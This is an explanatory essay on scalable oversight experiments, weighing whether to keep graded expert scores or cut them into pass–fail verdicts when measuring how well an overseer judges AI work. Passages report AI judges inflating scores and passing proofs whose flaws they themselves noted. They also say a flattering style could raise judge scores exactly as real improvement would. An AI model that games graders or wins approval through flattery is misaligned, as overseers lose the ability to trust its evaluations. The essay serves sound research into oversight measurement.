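# Turning graded quality scores into pass–fail verdicts in oversight experiments

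## Where the cutoff enters an oversight experiment

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how a weaker judge can reliably supervise a stronger AI system. Developers train today's language models partly on people's ratings of the models' work, and that method breaks down once the work is too difficult for the raters to assess. Researchers have proposed several ways to help the rater. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. In critique assistance, a model lists the flaws it finds in a piece of work, and a person reads the list before rating the work. An oversight experiment tests whether such help makes the weaker judge more accurate.

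In an oversight experiment, an AI system produces outputs such as answers, summaries, code, or research plans. An overseer, either a person or a weaker model, judges these outputs but can't do so reliably alone. The overseer follows a protocol, which is a procedure for judging, such as working alone, using a critic's notes, or deciding after a debate. The experimenter has a more trustworthy judgment of the same outputs, called the reference, which the overseer never sees. The experimenter then compares protocols to find which one brings the overseer's judgments closest to the reference.

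If the AI were beyond everyone's competence, nobody could supply the reference. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) took up a way around this that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021, called "sandwiching". The experimenter picks a task on which the model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the specialists, who only evaluate the result at the end. Cotra's example was whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without asking a doctor or opening a medical text.

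In their experiment, though, Bowman and colleagues left the specialists out. They used multiple-choice questions so that an existing answer key could replace the experts. Some questions came from professional and academic exams, and others were about a 5,000-word story that participants had five minutes to skim. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Debate researchers have also mostly relied on known answers instead of experts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares how often the judge is right under debate and under consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) chose code and logic puzzles for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* because a program can check the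 solutions.

When each question has one right answer, accuracy is the share of the overseer's judgments that are right, and the experimenter doesn't have to decide how good is good enough. But such questions are far from the work that people most want to oversee. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) called the early reading-comprehension tests a "toy setting" that was invaluable for starting the field but needed more realistic successors.

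### Why open-ended work yields grades

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, success is verifiable and experts agree about it. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may differ about whether an output is good. A fuzzy task can still have a yes-or-no answer rather than a graded one, as in one of their examples, spotting objects in a picture. But long pieces of work are usually both fuzzy and graded, because they can be good in some respects and bad in others.

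In McAleese and colleagues' study, one review of a faulty program might correctly describe a serious bug but also report a problem that does not exist, while another review of the same program makes no mistakes but mentions only two quibbles. There is no answer key to settle which is better, so they asked contractors to rate each review from 1 to 7 on several separate features, such as whether it caught a known bug and whether it invented any, and then on overall helpfulness. Experts who mark an essay, a research proposal or a software specification similarly give a number on a scale. When that number is the standard for checking the overseer, it is called the reference grade.

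Accuracy in the old sense no longer applies, because an overseer who gives an output a 3 when the expert gives it a 4 is neither right nor wrong, only a point off. One way to recover accuracy is to choose a cutoff and replace each score with a verdict. Outputs that score at or above the cutoff count as acceptable and pass, and the rest fail. Statisticians call this dichotomization.

Each output has two scores, a reference grade from experts and a score from the overseer, and an experimenter can apply a cutoff to either or both. A cutoff on the reference grade is a claim about which outputs are acceptable, such as those that experts grade 4 or above. A cutoff on the overseer's score is a rule for acting on the overseer's opinion, such as letting an output through when the overseer gives it a 4. The two cutoffs can be different numbers.

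### Ten outputs, three cutoffs

Suppose experts and an overseer each score ten outputs from 1 to 5.

| Output | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grade | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Overseer score | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The overseer matches the expert on three outputs and is off by one point on the other seven. The two sets of scores are fairly well correlated (about 0.77). Applying one cutoff to both rows turns the scores into pass–fail verdicts. A false acceptance is an unacceptable output that the overseer passes, and a false rejection is an acceptable one that the overseer fails.

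| Cutoff | Experts pass | Overseer passes | False acceptance | False rejection | Binary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8 | C | none | 9/10 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | E | F | 8/10 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | H | I | 8/10 |

The overseer's scores are the same in every row, but the cutoff changes which of its seven one-point misses count as errors. A miss counts only if the cutoff separates the overseer's score from the reference grade, so each cutoff counts a different set of misses, and the misses on A and B don't count at any of the three. The pass share, the fraction of outputs whose reference grade reaches the cutoff, also drops from 70% to 50% to 20% as the cutoff rises.

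Applying a cutoff to only one set of scores gives a different kind of result, a pair of averages. With a cutoff of 4 on the expert grades alone, the overseer gives the acceptable outputs 4.2 on average and the unacceptable ones 2.6, which shows how far apart the overseer scores good and bad work. With the same cutoff on the overseer's scores alone, the outputs the overseer passes have an average expert grade of 4.2 and the rejected ones 2.4, which shows the quality of the work that gets through. If the experimenter cuts the expert grades at 4 but the overseer's scores at 3, accuracy falls to 7/10 and all three errors are false acceptances. From "70% accurate" alone, a reader could not tell whether this overseer judges badly or has a low bar.

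### A model of grades and verdicts

A small model makes these relations easier to handle. Suppose each output has a true quality *q*, a number that nobody observes directly. Statisticians call such a number latent. An expert who grades the output reports

*r* = *q* + *e*,

where *e* is measurement error: the expert was tired, skipped a paragraph, or reads the scale a little differently from a colleague. The overseer reports

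*s* = *q* + *b* + *d*,

where *d* is the overseer's own error and *b* is leniency, the amount by which this overseer tends to score everything too high (or too low, if *b* is negative). The reference verdict is a pass when *r* is at least *c*, the cutoff on the reference side. The overseer's verdict is a pass when *s* is at least *k*, the cutoff on the overseer's side. Real grades come in whole points, and the model ignores the rounding.

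A verdict records only which side of the cutoff the score fell on. With *c* at 4, scores of 4.1 and 5 both become a pass, and scores of 3.9 and 1 both become a fail. Measurement error affects some verdicts much more than others. If the expert's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point, an output of true quality 3.0 passes by mistake about 2% of the time, and one of true quality 3.9 about 42% of the time. The second output is borderline, meaning its quality is so close to the cutoff that error alone could flip its verdict.

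Raising an overseer's leniency by one point has exactly the same effect on the verdicts as lowering the cutoff *k* by one point, so a reader who has only the verdicts cannot tell a generous overseer from a low cutoff. Discrimination, which is how well the scores separate better outputs from worse ones regardless of the cutoff, depends instead on the spread of *d*.

The model's weak spot is its assumption that each item has a single true quality, *q*. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers graded research proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their grades. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread the text, which fits the idea of error around a true value. Others were substantive disputes about how well a technique would work, and it is less clear that two people in such a dispute are giving noisy readings of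 the same number. The model is still a reasonable place to start, but part of its error term may be honest difference of opinion.

### What oversight experiments have done with their references

Very few oversight experiments have converted graded expert reference scores into pass–fail verdicts. Most sandwiching and debate experiments had no grades to convert, because their questions came with answer keys. Any scores in that work tend to be the overseer's. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), for instance, each answer is either true or false, and the judge assigns a probability to each. The proposed measure is how much better an AI does by arguing for the true answer than for the false one.

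Researchers have since used sandwiching on open-ended work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to documents that specify what software should do, with a non-expert user steering the model and an expert evaluating. It frames the effect of an oversight method as the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve. That gap can shrink gradually, so measuring it doesn't require a passing mark.

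Critique-assistance experiments have used graded scales from early on. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries and rate each summary from 1 to 7, and did not convert the ratings to pass–fail verdicts. Raters gave model-written summaries an average of 5.6 without help and 4.9 with model-written critiques. These are the overseers' own ratings, so the lower average is more accurate only if the summaries really were worse than they looked. To check that, Saunders and colleagues had writers produce deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with critiques. The planted flaws gave the experiment a yes-or-no reference without a cutoff on the rating scale.

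McAleese and colleagues did much the same with code, paying contractors to insert bugs. Their ratings ran from 1 to 7, with 4 labelled "I'm unsure", but they reported some results as rates, such as the rate of comprehensive critiques. Converting ratings into rates seems to require a cutoff, which they don't give in their description of the method. For their main comparisons, they avoided the issue by asking which of two critiques got the higher score. To measure human judges' accuracy directly, they used programming problems where a test suite decides which solution passes, and there the critics gave no significant help.

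The clearest case of an oversight experiment that reduced its ratings to two categories is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking that applied the cutoff to the overseers' ratings. Raters could label a sentence from an AI's answer "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported", "Disputed" or "Doesn't require attribution". In every accuracy calculation, Jain and colleagues counted all of these except "Accurate" as inaccurate, and marked "Can't confidently assess" as an error. They presumably made the ratings binary because the reference, a majority vote of three specially trained raters, already was. The cutoff is strict, since it treats a claim rated "Disputed" the same as one rated "Inaccurate".

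Strict cutoffs like this are common when the overseer is a model with a checklist. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), an AI judge answers a series of yes-or-no checks, and an output passes only if every answer is yes. The cutoff could just as easily allow one "no" without changing any of the judge's answers.

Baig and colleagues obtained right and wrong answers differently, by turning their 1–5 grades into pairs of proposals and asking AI models which of each pair the researchers preferred. They kept only pairs at least two points apart, and only grades in which the researcher had reported strong confidence. They state the scale and give agreement between people as the reason for these choices. Agreement was an estimated 77% on the final 92 pairs, against 53% for the researchers' preferences before discussion and filtering. The two-point rule removes close calls but does not set a single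 score that divides good proposals from bad.

The closest example of a graded reference split in two is *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. The reference is the soundness scores that peer reviewers gave to submissions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Proposals from papers with a mean score of 3 or more were labelled "high soundness" and those with a mean of 2 or less "low". Ho and colleagues dropped everything in between "to improve class separation", along with papers on which the reviewers disagreed widely or had little confidence. The paper reports the scale, the cutoffs and the reason for leaving a gap between them, but it is an oversight experiment only in a loose sense, because people wrote the papers behind the proposals and the comparison is between prompts.

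The experiment by Ho and colleagues shows the overseer's cutoff moving while the reference stays fixed. Under an ordinary prompt, the twelve models passed 74.0% of the low-soundness proposals on average. When told to answer "low" unless a proposal was clearly strong, they passed 19.9%, and the share of high-soundness proposals they recognised fell from 91.8% to 36.2%.

The best-documented cutoffs for graded work, with a stated number and a stated meaning, come from evaluations that test whether an AI system or agent did a task, not how well an overseer judged it. *FrontierScience* (2026) is typical. It gives each research question a ten-point rubric, has a model award the points, and counts seven or more as success, on the ground that seven points make a suitable solution. It leaves open that others might average the points or set the cutoff elsewhere. METR, an organisation that evaluates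 AI agents, also applies cutoffs to some of its long tasks. Oversight researchers who want a pass mark for open-ended work have mostly these evaluations to borrow from, and they were designed to answer a different question.

Those who would keep the grades think an experiment should measure how closely the overseer's scores follow the experts', because a cutoff discards most of what the experts reported and lets the choice of one number affect the result. Others favour pass–fail verdicts. They argue that oversight ends in a decision to accept or refuse a piece of work, so an experiment should report how often the overseer decides correctly.

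## The case for keeping the grades

Grading a research proposal or a long program takes an expert considerable time, so experiments on open-ended work rarely have many graded outputs. The oldest complaint against cutoffs is that they discard some of the information in those grades. An experimenter who replaces grades with pass–fail verdicts needs more outputs to learn the same thing, and we can calculate how many more with a standard statistical model.

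### The price in graded outputs

Suppose non-experts use an AI to write software specifications, some under protocol A and others under protocol B, and experts grade every specification. The experimenter wants to know whether B leads to better work. Assume the grades are normally distributed under both protocols with the same standard deviation, scaled to 1. B's average is higher by a small amount δ, and each protocol has *n* graded outputs.

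An experimenter who keeps the grades compares two averages. The expected difference between them is δ. Each average has variance 1/*n*, so their difference has variance 2/*n*.

An experimenter who turns the grades into pass–fail verdicts compares two pass shares instead. Let *p* be the pass share and *z* the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction *p* of the area below it. When half the outputs pass, *z* is 0, and when 80% pass, it is 0.84. Raising every grade by δ moves a thin slice of outputs over the cutoff. The slice is δ wide and φ(*z*) high, where φ(*z*) is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff, so the pass share rises by about δφ(*z*). The difference between the two pass shares has a variance of about 2*p*(1−*p*)/*n*.

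How easily an experiment detects a difference depends on the square of the difference divided by its variance. That comes to *n*δ²/2 for the grades and *n*δ²φ(*z*)²/(2*p*(1−*p*)) for the verdicts. Dividing the second by the first gives the relative efficiency of the verdicts:

φ(*z*)² / (*p*(1−*p*)).

δ and *n* drop out, so the efficiency depends only on the pass share. At a pass share of one half it is 0.64, so 100 verdicts give about as much information as 64 grades.

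Suppose the true difference between the protocols is 0.3 standard deviations, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. Using grades, the experiment needs about 175 outputs per protocol. Using verdicts, it needs more, and how many more depends on where the cutoff falls.

| Pass share | Relative efficiency | Outputs needed per protocol |
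|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 272 |
| 80% | 0.49 | 356 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 515 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 793 |

Putting the pass–fail cutoff at the median requires the fewest extra outputs, but that is still almost a hundred per protocol. A strict cutoff that passes 10% of outputs is as inefficient as a lax one that passes 90%, because in both cases most outputs lie so far from the cutoff that a modest change in quality cannot alter their verdicts. If the cutoff stays fixed, this problem gets worse as the AI improves at the task and more of its work passes.

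### What happens to a correlation

When experimenters compare two protocols, they treat the expert grade as the outcome that the protocol is supposed to improve. They can also ask how closely an overseer's scores follow the experts' grades, and the natural measure of that is a correlation. The classic work here comes from psychology, where Cohen's *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983) examined what happens to the correlation between two normally distributed variables when a researcher splits one of them into two categories.

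The correlation shrinks by a factor of φ(*z*)/√(*p*(1−*p*)), which is 0.798 for a cut at the mean. Squaring that factor gives the relative efficiency again, so a variable that explained a share *r*² of the variance in the other explains only 0.637*r*² after the cut. (Cohen's abstract prints .647, but his derivation gives .637.) In Cohen's example, with a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 cases, the usual test detects the correlation 78% of the time. After a cut at the mean, it does so 57% of the time, the same power as 50 uncut cases, so the cut is equivalent to discarding 38% of the sample. Reaching 80% power takes 133 cases after the cut, compared with 84 without it.

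Binary accuracy, as in the example of the ten outputs, comes from splitting both variables into two categories. Cohen calculated that this reduces the explained variance from *r*² to 0.405*r*² (0.637² × *r*²), a loss equivalent to discarding 60% of the cases. In his example, the 80 cases give only as much statistical power as 32 would without the splits.

That second figure rests on a mistake, though a small one for weak correlations. Cohen assumed that the second cut shrinks the correlation by the same factor as the first. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (2002) that when both cuts fall at the mean, a correlation of *r* becomes 2·arcsin(*r*)/π. For Cohen's *r* of 0.30, this gives 0.194 instead of his 0.191, so the loss of explained variance stays close to his 60%. The error is larger for a good overseer. The overseer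 of the ten outputs in the earlier example had a correlation of about 0.77 with the experts, which Cohen's formula would reduce to 0.49 and the corrected one to 0.56. The explained variance then falls by a little under half, rather than by 60%. Quoting the 0.405 as a general law therefore overstates the loss for the overseers that an experimenter would most like to find.

MacCallum and colleagues were mainly concerned with predictors, the variables a researcher uses to explain something else. Psychologists often split people into "high" and "low" scorers on a scale of anxiety or self-esteem and compare the two groups. In an oversight experiment, the expert grade is the predictor when the experimenter asks how the overseer's score depends on the quality of the work.

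To show the effect, MacCallum and colleagues drew 50 cases from a population in which the correlation was 0.40. The sample correlation was 0.30 and statistically significant (*p* = .03). Splitting the predictor at its median reduced the correlation to 0.21, which was no longer significant (*p* = .15). Splitting both variables reduced it to 0.06.

In a single sample, splitting the predictor into two categories can raise the observed correlation by chance. It did so in 2,430 of 10,000 simulated samples of 50 cases with a true correlation of 0.30, and in 434 when the samples had 300 cases. An experimenter with a few dozen graded outputs may well find that pass–fail verdicts give the stronger result, but this is not evidence that the verdicts are the better measure.

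Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, made the case to doctors, also about predictors. They estimated that cutting a variable at the median is equivalent to discarding about a third of the data, in line with Cohen. They also objected that a cut treats nearly identical people on either side of it as very different, and that it hides any curve in the relation between two variables. For example, an overseer might reliably tell terrible work from mediocre work but give good and excellent work the same scores. A table of pass–fail verdicts could not show this flattening at the top, which would be visible in the grades.

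### Evidence from outcomes

Comparing two protocols is closer to a clinical trial, in which patients receive one treatment or another and doctors then rate how they are doing. Trial statisticians have argued for decades about cutting such ratings into two categories. Erik van Zwet's blog post *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026) describes his study with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomised trials. About a third had a numerical outcome and the rest a binary one. The trials with binary outcomes had larger samples on average, but also larger standard errors and fewer significant results. The statisticians conclude that researchers enlarge their samples to make up for binary outcomes, but not by enough. Some of those outcomes, such as death, are binary by nature, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of cutting graded outcomes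 in two.

*The added value of ordinal analysis in clinical trials* (Roozenbeek, Lingsma and colleagues, 2011) reanalyzes a trial of steroids for head injury with 9,554 patients. Doctors had rated each patient after six months on a five-point scale from dead to good recovery, which is about as coarse as the scales in oversight experiments. With the customary cutoff between severe and moderate disability, the steroids' harmful effect was not significant (*p* = 0.096). With a method that keeps the order of the ratings and estimates one common effect across all possible cutoffs, the harm was clear (*p* = 0.0007). *Efficiency gains resulting from the ordinal analysis of a functional outcome scale* reports a similar benefit in a trial of blood-pressure treatment after stroke, where keeping the order of the ratings was worth more than doubling the sample.

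The head-injury trial also provides some evidence for using a cutoff. A cutoff between death and survival gave a larger test statistic than the ordered analysis did, 4.16 against 3.41. The steroids seem to have acted mostly on whether patients died, so this cutoff picked up the effect best. But the best cutoff is hard to know beforehand. The ordered analysis required no such guess, and it gave a larger test statistic than the other two cutoffs that Roozenbeek and colleagues tried. Altman and Royston warn that trying several cutoffs and keeping the most convincing one exaggerates the effect.

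A treatment can also increase both good and poor outcomes. *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes* cites a stroke trial in which patients on the clot-dissolving drug alteplase had more of both than the control group. A single pass–fail cutoff can detect only one of these changes. An oversight protocol might have the same effect if, say, a critic's notes helped careful users improve their work but misled careless ones. Comparing average grades would not be enough either, since the gains and losses could cancel out. The experimenter has to examine the distribution of grades, which pass–fail verdicts don't preserve.

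### What no number of verdicts can reveal

A larger sample makes up for lost efficiency, but some changes in the scores have no effect on the verdicts, however many outputs the experimenter collects. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) identifies these changes in the context of training, where a judge model marks a language model's answers on several criteria and the marks serve as the reward. Developers often reduce each mark to pass or fail. The same reasoning applies to an overseer's scores in an experiment, since those scores are also converted to verdicts with a cutoff.

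If a judge passes answers that score above 6 out of ten, doubling every score's distance from 6 leaves every verdict the same. A 5.5 becomes a 5 and a 7 becomes an 8, but no score crosses the cutoff. Cole calls this a stretch. It turns each score *S* into τ + *d*(*S* − τ), where τ is the cutoff and *d* is any positive number. If a judge marks seven criteria, the scores on each can be stretched by a different factor without changing which criteria each answer passes. This holds however the scores are distributed.

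A middle grade helps because it adds a second cutoff. Suppose the scores follow a normal curve with mean 6.5 and standard deviation 1, so that about 69% of answers pass. After the stretch the mean is 7 and the standard deviation 2, and still 69% pass. If the judge also reports which failing answers scored above 5, the stretch becomes visible, because the share of all answers above 5 falls from 93% to 84%. A normal curve has two unknowns, its mean and its standard deviation. One pass share can't determine both, but two shares at two known cutoffs can. Cole proves that, when scores are normal, no stretch can therefore leave the shares of all three grades unchanged, and that a fourth or fifth grade adds nothing here. If one criterion is still graded pass–fail, a stretch in its scores can still go undetected.

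In an oversight experiment, a protocol could make an overseer much better at telling good work from bad without changing any verdict. For example, a critic's notes might lead the overseer to give sound work an 8 instead of a 7, and flawed work a 5 instead of a 5.5. If neither change crosses the pass mark, pass–fail accuracy stays the same, and an experimenter who had only the verdicts would report that the notes did nothing.

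Even with a third grade, changes within a grade stay hidden. If the judge reports only "fail", "partial" and "pass", nobody can tell a score just above the upper cutoff from a perfect one. Scores that follow a normal curve leave little room for such changes, because the curve's shape is fixed in advance, but real scores need not follow one. A finer scale reveals some of these changes, but not all.

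The second problem remains even if the judge reports exact scores. In Cole's model, each criterion's score depends partly on a common factor, which one can think of as overall quality as the judge sees it, and some criteria depend on it more than others. When answers really improve, all the scores rise in proportion to that dependence. A flattering or polished style could raise them in the same proportions. The two cases would then produce identical scores on any scale, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as an expert's check. Cole constructed a pair of cases in which the grade tables matched to within rounding error, although the model implied an 18-point difference in the accuracy of the answers.

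To try this on real scores, Cole trained a small language model on two sets of questions with known answers, MATH and SciBench, and on HealthBench, a set of clinical tasks. A larger model judged each answer on seven criteria for the first two sets and four for the third. Cole fitted the normal model to 8,192 early answers in each set and then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, which makes 14 tests for MATH and SciBench together. The stretch changed the distribution of verdicts in all 14 tests with three grades and in none with pass–fail. The three-grade changes ranged from 0.023 to 0.115 on MATH and from 0.025 to 0.112 on SciBench, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. With three grades and 1,024 answers, a statistical test could detect the stretch at least 96.5% of the time. That is the best case, because the test used the exact distributions, which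 a real experimenter would have to estimate.

These tests confirm the arithmetic on realistic numbers, but Cole made the stretches on purpose. Four searches through answers collected during training found no change that was both harmful and perfectly hidden from the grades. It is unknown how often stretches occur in practice, in training or in oversight experiments.

Part of the case also depends on how well the common-factor model fits. Cole tested whether the common factor could predict how grades shifted during ordinary training. On MATH the prediction error was 0.119, against 0.322 for assuming no change, and on SciBench it was 0.076 against 0.314. On HealthBench the model did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 0.142 against 0.106. Cole suspects that the varied clinical tasks moved each criterion separately. The basic argument still holds, since a stretch around a single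 cutoff is invisible whatever the distribution. But the HealthBench result weakens the account of what remains hidden after a third grade is added, and HealthBench is the set of tasks most like the open-ended work in oversight experiments.

Grades have a drawback too. The proof requires the judge's cutoffs to stay fixed, but in Cole's data they drifted several times more than chance would explain. Using more grades means holding more cutoffs steady, with two on a three-grade scale and four on a five-grade scale.

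### Coarse, skewed and noisy grades

An experimenter who prefers verdicts can answer that real grades don't follow a smooth normal curve. They are whole numbers, they cluster at one end of the scale, and two experts often disagree by a point. If the grades were never very informative, turning them into pass–fail verdicts can't lose much information.

Converting grades to verdicts does lose less when the grades are coarse. The figure of 0.64 compares verdicts with a perfectly fine scale, and nobody grades on one. The same calculation gives an efficiency of 0.90 for five equally common grades and 0.79 for three, so the fair comparison for a five-point scale is 0.64 against 0.90. In the earlier example, the experimenter would need about 195 outputs per protocol with five grades and 272 with verdicts, which is 40% more instead of 55% more. The small loss with five grades agrees with Altman and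 Royston's remark that four or five groups lose little. A few grades therefore recover most of the information that a cutoff discards, and experts don't need to grade to the nearest decimal.

A skewed or unusual distribution of grades can favor either averages or pass–fail verdicts. When a protocol shifts all the grades by a small amount, the change in the pass share depends on how many outputs are at the cutoff. For a flat distribution, in which every grade is equally common, a median cut has an efficiency of 0.33 compared with averages. For a sharply peaked distribution with long tails (the double exponential), it has an efficiency of 2, so the verdicts beat the averages. Cohen conceded that such cases exist, though he thought them uncommon and guessed that in real data the constants in his formulas might be 1% to 15% higher. A scale from 1 to 5 has no room for long tails, so the exception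 is unlikely to apply to expert grades.

Grades that cluster around two values are more plausible. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), the models gave 90% most often, with another large cluster at 0%. If a protocol works by turning failures into successes, a cutoff between the clusters captures nearly all of the important change. If it makes all the work slightly better, the same cutoff misses most of the change, because few outputs are close enough to cross it. MacCallum and colleagues accept a cutoff in cases like the first, where there really are two kinds of thing and a clear point on the scale divides them, as might be true of programs that run and programs that crash. They insist that researchers show the two kinds exist, using a statistical method designed to find them, because a cutoff will split any data into two groups.

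For skewed grades there is also an alternative to cutting. The experimenter can compare every output from one protocol with every output from the other and count how often the first has the higher grade. This is the Mann–Whitney test, and it uses only the order of the grades, so stretching one end of the scale doesn't change the result. Van Zwet points out that it keeps about 95% of the efficiency of comparing averages when the grades are normal. A commenter on his post raised a better objection. If two groups both average 0 but have standard deviations of 1 and 2, 31% of the first group and 40% of the second fall below −0.5. A cutoff there finds a difference that a comparison of averages would miss. Van Zwet accepted the point and replied that whether to count this as a difference depends on the context. In oversight one often would, since a protocol that produces more disasters at the same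 average quality is worse. But the experimenter could also see that in the spread of the grades.

Turning noisy grades into pass–fail verdicts makes them less reliable. The argument from noise is that a grade may be unreliable to the point but can still be trusted to show whether the work is good or bad. Cohen answered that a cut keeps the measurement error and adds a rounding error. MacCallum and colleagues tested this with simulated scores, using the standard measure of reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences and not from error. Starting from a reliability of 0.80, a cut at the median left between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on whether they compared the verdict with the true score, with the verdict that the true score would earn, or with the chance that the thing measured would pass. Starting from 0.60, it left between 0.31 and 0.40. Like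 the earlier model of grades and verdicts, the simulation leaves out honest disagreement between experts, but a cut doesn't settle that either.

Real judges' middle grades seem to carry information. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of AI judges, each judge marks an agent's work 0, 0.5 or 1. When the researchers merged the 0.5 marks into the other two, one small model's agreement with the right answers rose from 84% to 97%, and the judges who used 0.5 most gained most. They conclude that the 0.5 marks are not random noise, but this doesn't quite follow, because a judge who gives more middle marks has more to gain from any merger, whatever the marks mean. Their tables of agreement between pairs of judges are better evidence. QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B each gave a 0.5 to about 16% of cases. Both would have given a 0.5 to the same case about 2.6% of the time by chance, but they did so 10.3%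 of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B agreed on a 0.5 in 9.7% of cases, against 5.6% expected by chance, so the middle grade was much less dependable for that pair. Biases that the models share could also produce this kind of agreement.

*QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares AI judges with experts on university-level mathematical proofs, found that asking for a strict pass or fail instead of a grade on its usual six-level scale did not make lenient judges stricter. They still accepted many proofs that the human graders had rejected. The judges often identified serious flaws in their written comments and then passed the proofs anyway. The pass–fail verdicts also gave less information about how far off the judges were.

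An experimenter who keeps the grades loses nothing, since anyone can apply a cutoff to them later, or even estimate the pass share from the grades themselves. One commenter on van Zwet's post compared this to choosing runners for the Olympics. A runner either makes the team or doesn't, but the coach still records times instead of just "fast" or "slow".

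## The case for pass–fail verdicts

Defenders of pass–fail verdicts rarely dispute that a cutoff loses information, but they doubt that the information was very useful. They prefer a plain verdict if two experts can't arrive at the same grade, or if the grade rewards an AI for half-finished work.

### Agreement with two labels and with three

Judging whether a report meets a requirement is usually easier than judging how close it comes, so graders ought to agree more on two labels than on three. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest numbers on this. The researchers collected 101 research requests of the kind people give to AI research assistants, and experts wrote 20 to 43 criteria for each. Three commercial systems answered the requests. Nine experts and three language models marked the reports against the criteria, which let the researchers check how well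 a model could replace a human grader.

They measured agreement with macro-F1. For a label such as "satisfied", precision is the share of the model's "satisfied" marks that match the expert's, and recall is the share of the expert's "satisfied" marks that the model also gave. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 values for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

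Macro-F1 ranged from 0.53 to 0.57 with three labels ("satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied") and from 0.72 to 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good work from bad.

Much of that gap comes from the number of labels. If a model assigns labels at random in the same proportions as the expert, its F1 for each label will, on average, equal that label's share. For example, if the expert marks 60% of criteria "satisfied", then about 60% of the model's "satisfied" marks will be correct, and they will cover about 60% of the expert's, so the F1 for that label is about 0.60. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores, and the shares add up to 1, so guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 1/2 with two labels and 1/3 with three, however common each label is.

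The real models' agreement averaged 0.730 with two labels and 0.545 with three, a gap of 0.185. Guessing alone would produce a gap of 0.167. After adjusting for guessing, the models still did better with two labels, covering 46% of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement, compared with 32% with three. Two labels may therefore have a real advantage, but the raw figures exaggerate it.

Another of their experiments shows the effect of guessing clearly. When a language model rewrote the criteria at greater length, agreement fell to 0.51–0.56 with two labels and 0.37–0.42 with three. The two-label figures still look much better, although the models were doing little more than guessing on either scale.

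The two-label figures also come from a prompt that asked the models for one of three labels. The researchers later counted every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Merging labels this way can't reduce the share of criteria on which two graders agree, because graders who agreed before still agree, and a "partially satisfied" now matches a "not satisfied". Testing whether people or models judge more reliably when they can only pass or fail something would take a different experiment, in which some graders choose between two labels and others among three.

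Merging left the ranking of the three systems unchanged. Gemini's system scored 0.677 with partial credit and 0.615 without, OpenAI's 0.664 and 0.597, and Perplexity's 0.566 and 0.487. A defender of verdicts can fairly say the middle label made no difference to the main result. But each report's score is a weighted average over about 26 criteria, so it remains a fine-grained grade even when every criterion is pass–fail. This is probably the best use of yes-or-no judgments in open-ended work, because graders make many small decisions that are easy to agree on and nobody has to turn the total score into a pass or fail.

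In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models judge the relevance of text passages to search queries, using grades from 0 to 3 in one condition and only "relevant" or "non-relevant" in the other. Human assessors had already graded the passages on the same four-grade scale. The researchers measured agreement with the human grades using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was higher with two labels for all four models on each of two sets of queries, ranging from 0.16 to 0.42 with two labels and from 0.09 to 0.24 with four.

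This is better evidence that graders agree more on verdicts, because the advantage remains after correcting for chance. The comparison is still not quite fair, because ordinary kappa counts a 2 in place of a 3 as a complete disagreement, just like a 0 in place of a 3. Near misses that hardly matter therefore lower the kappa of a four-point scale.

Yu and colleagues focused mainly on over-rating, which happens when a model gives a passage a higher label than the human did. The models over-rated 45% to 67% of passages on the four-point scale and 19% to 45% with two labels. To make the results comparable, the researchers then converted the four grades into verdicts, using the standard rule for these data that a 2 or 3 counts as relevant. This produced less over-rating than asking the models for verdicts directly.

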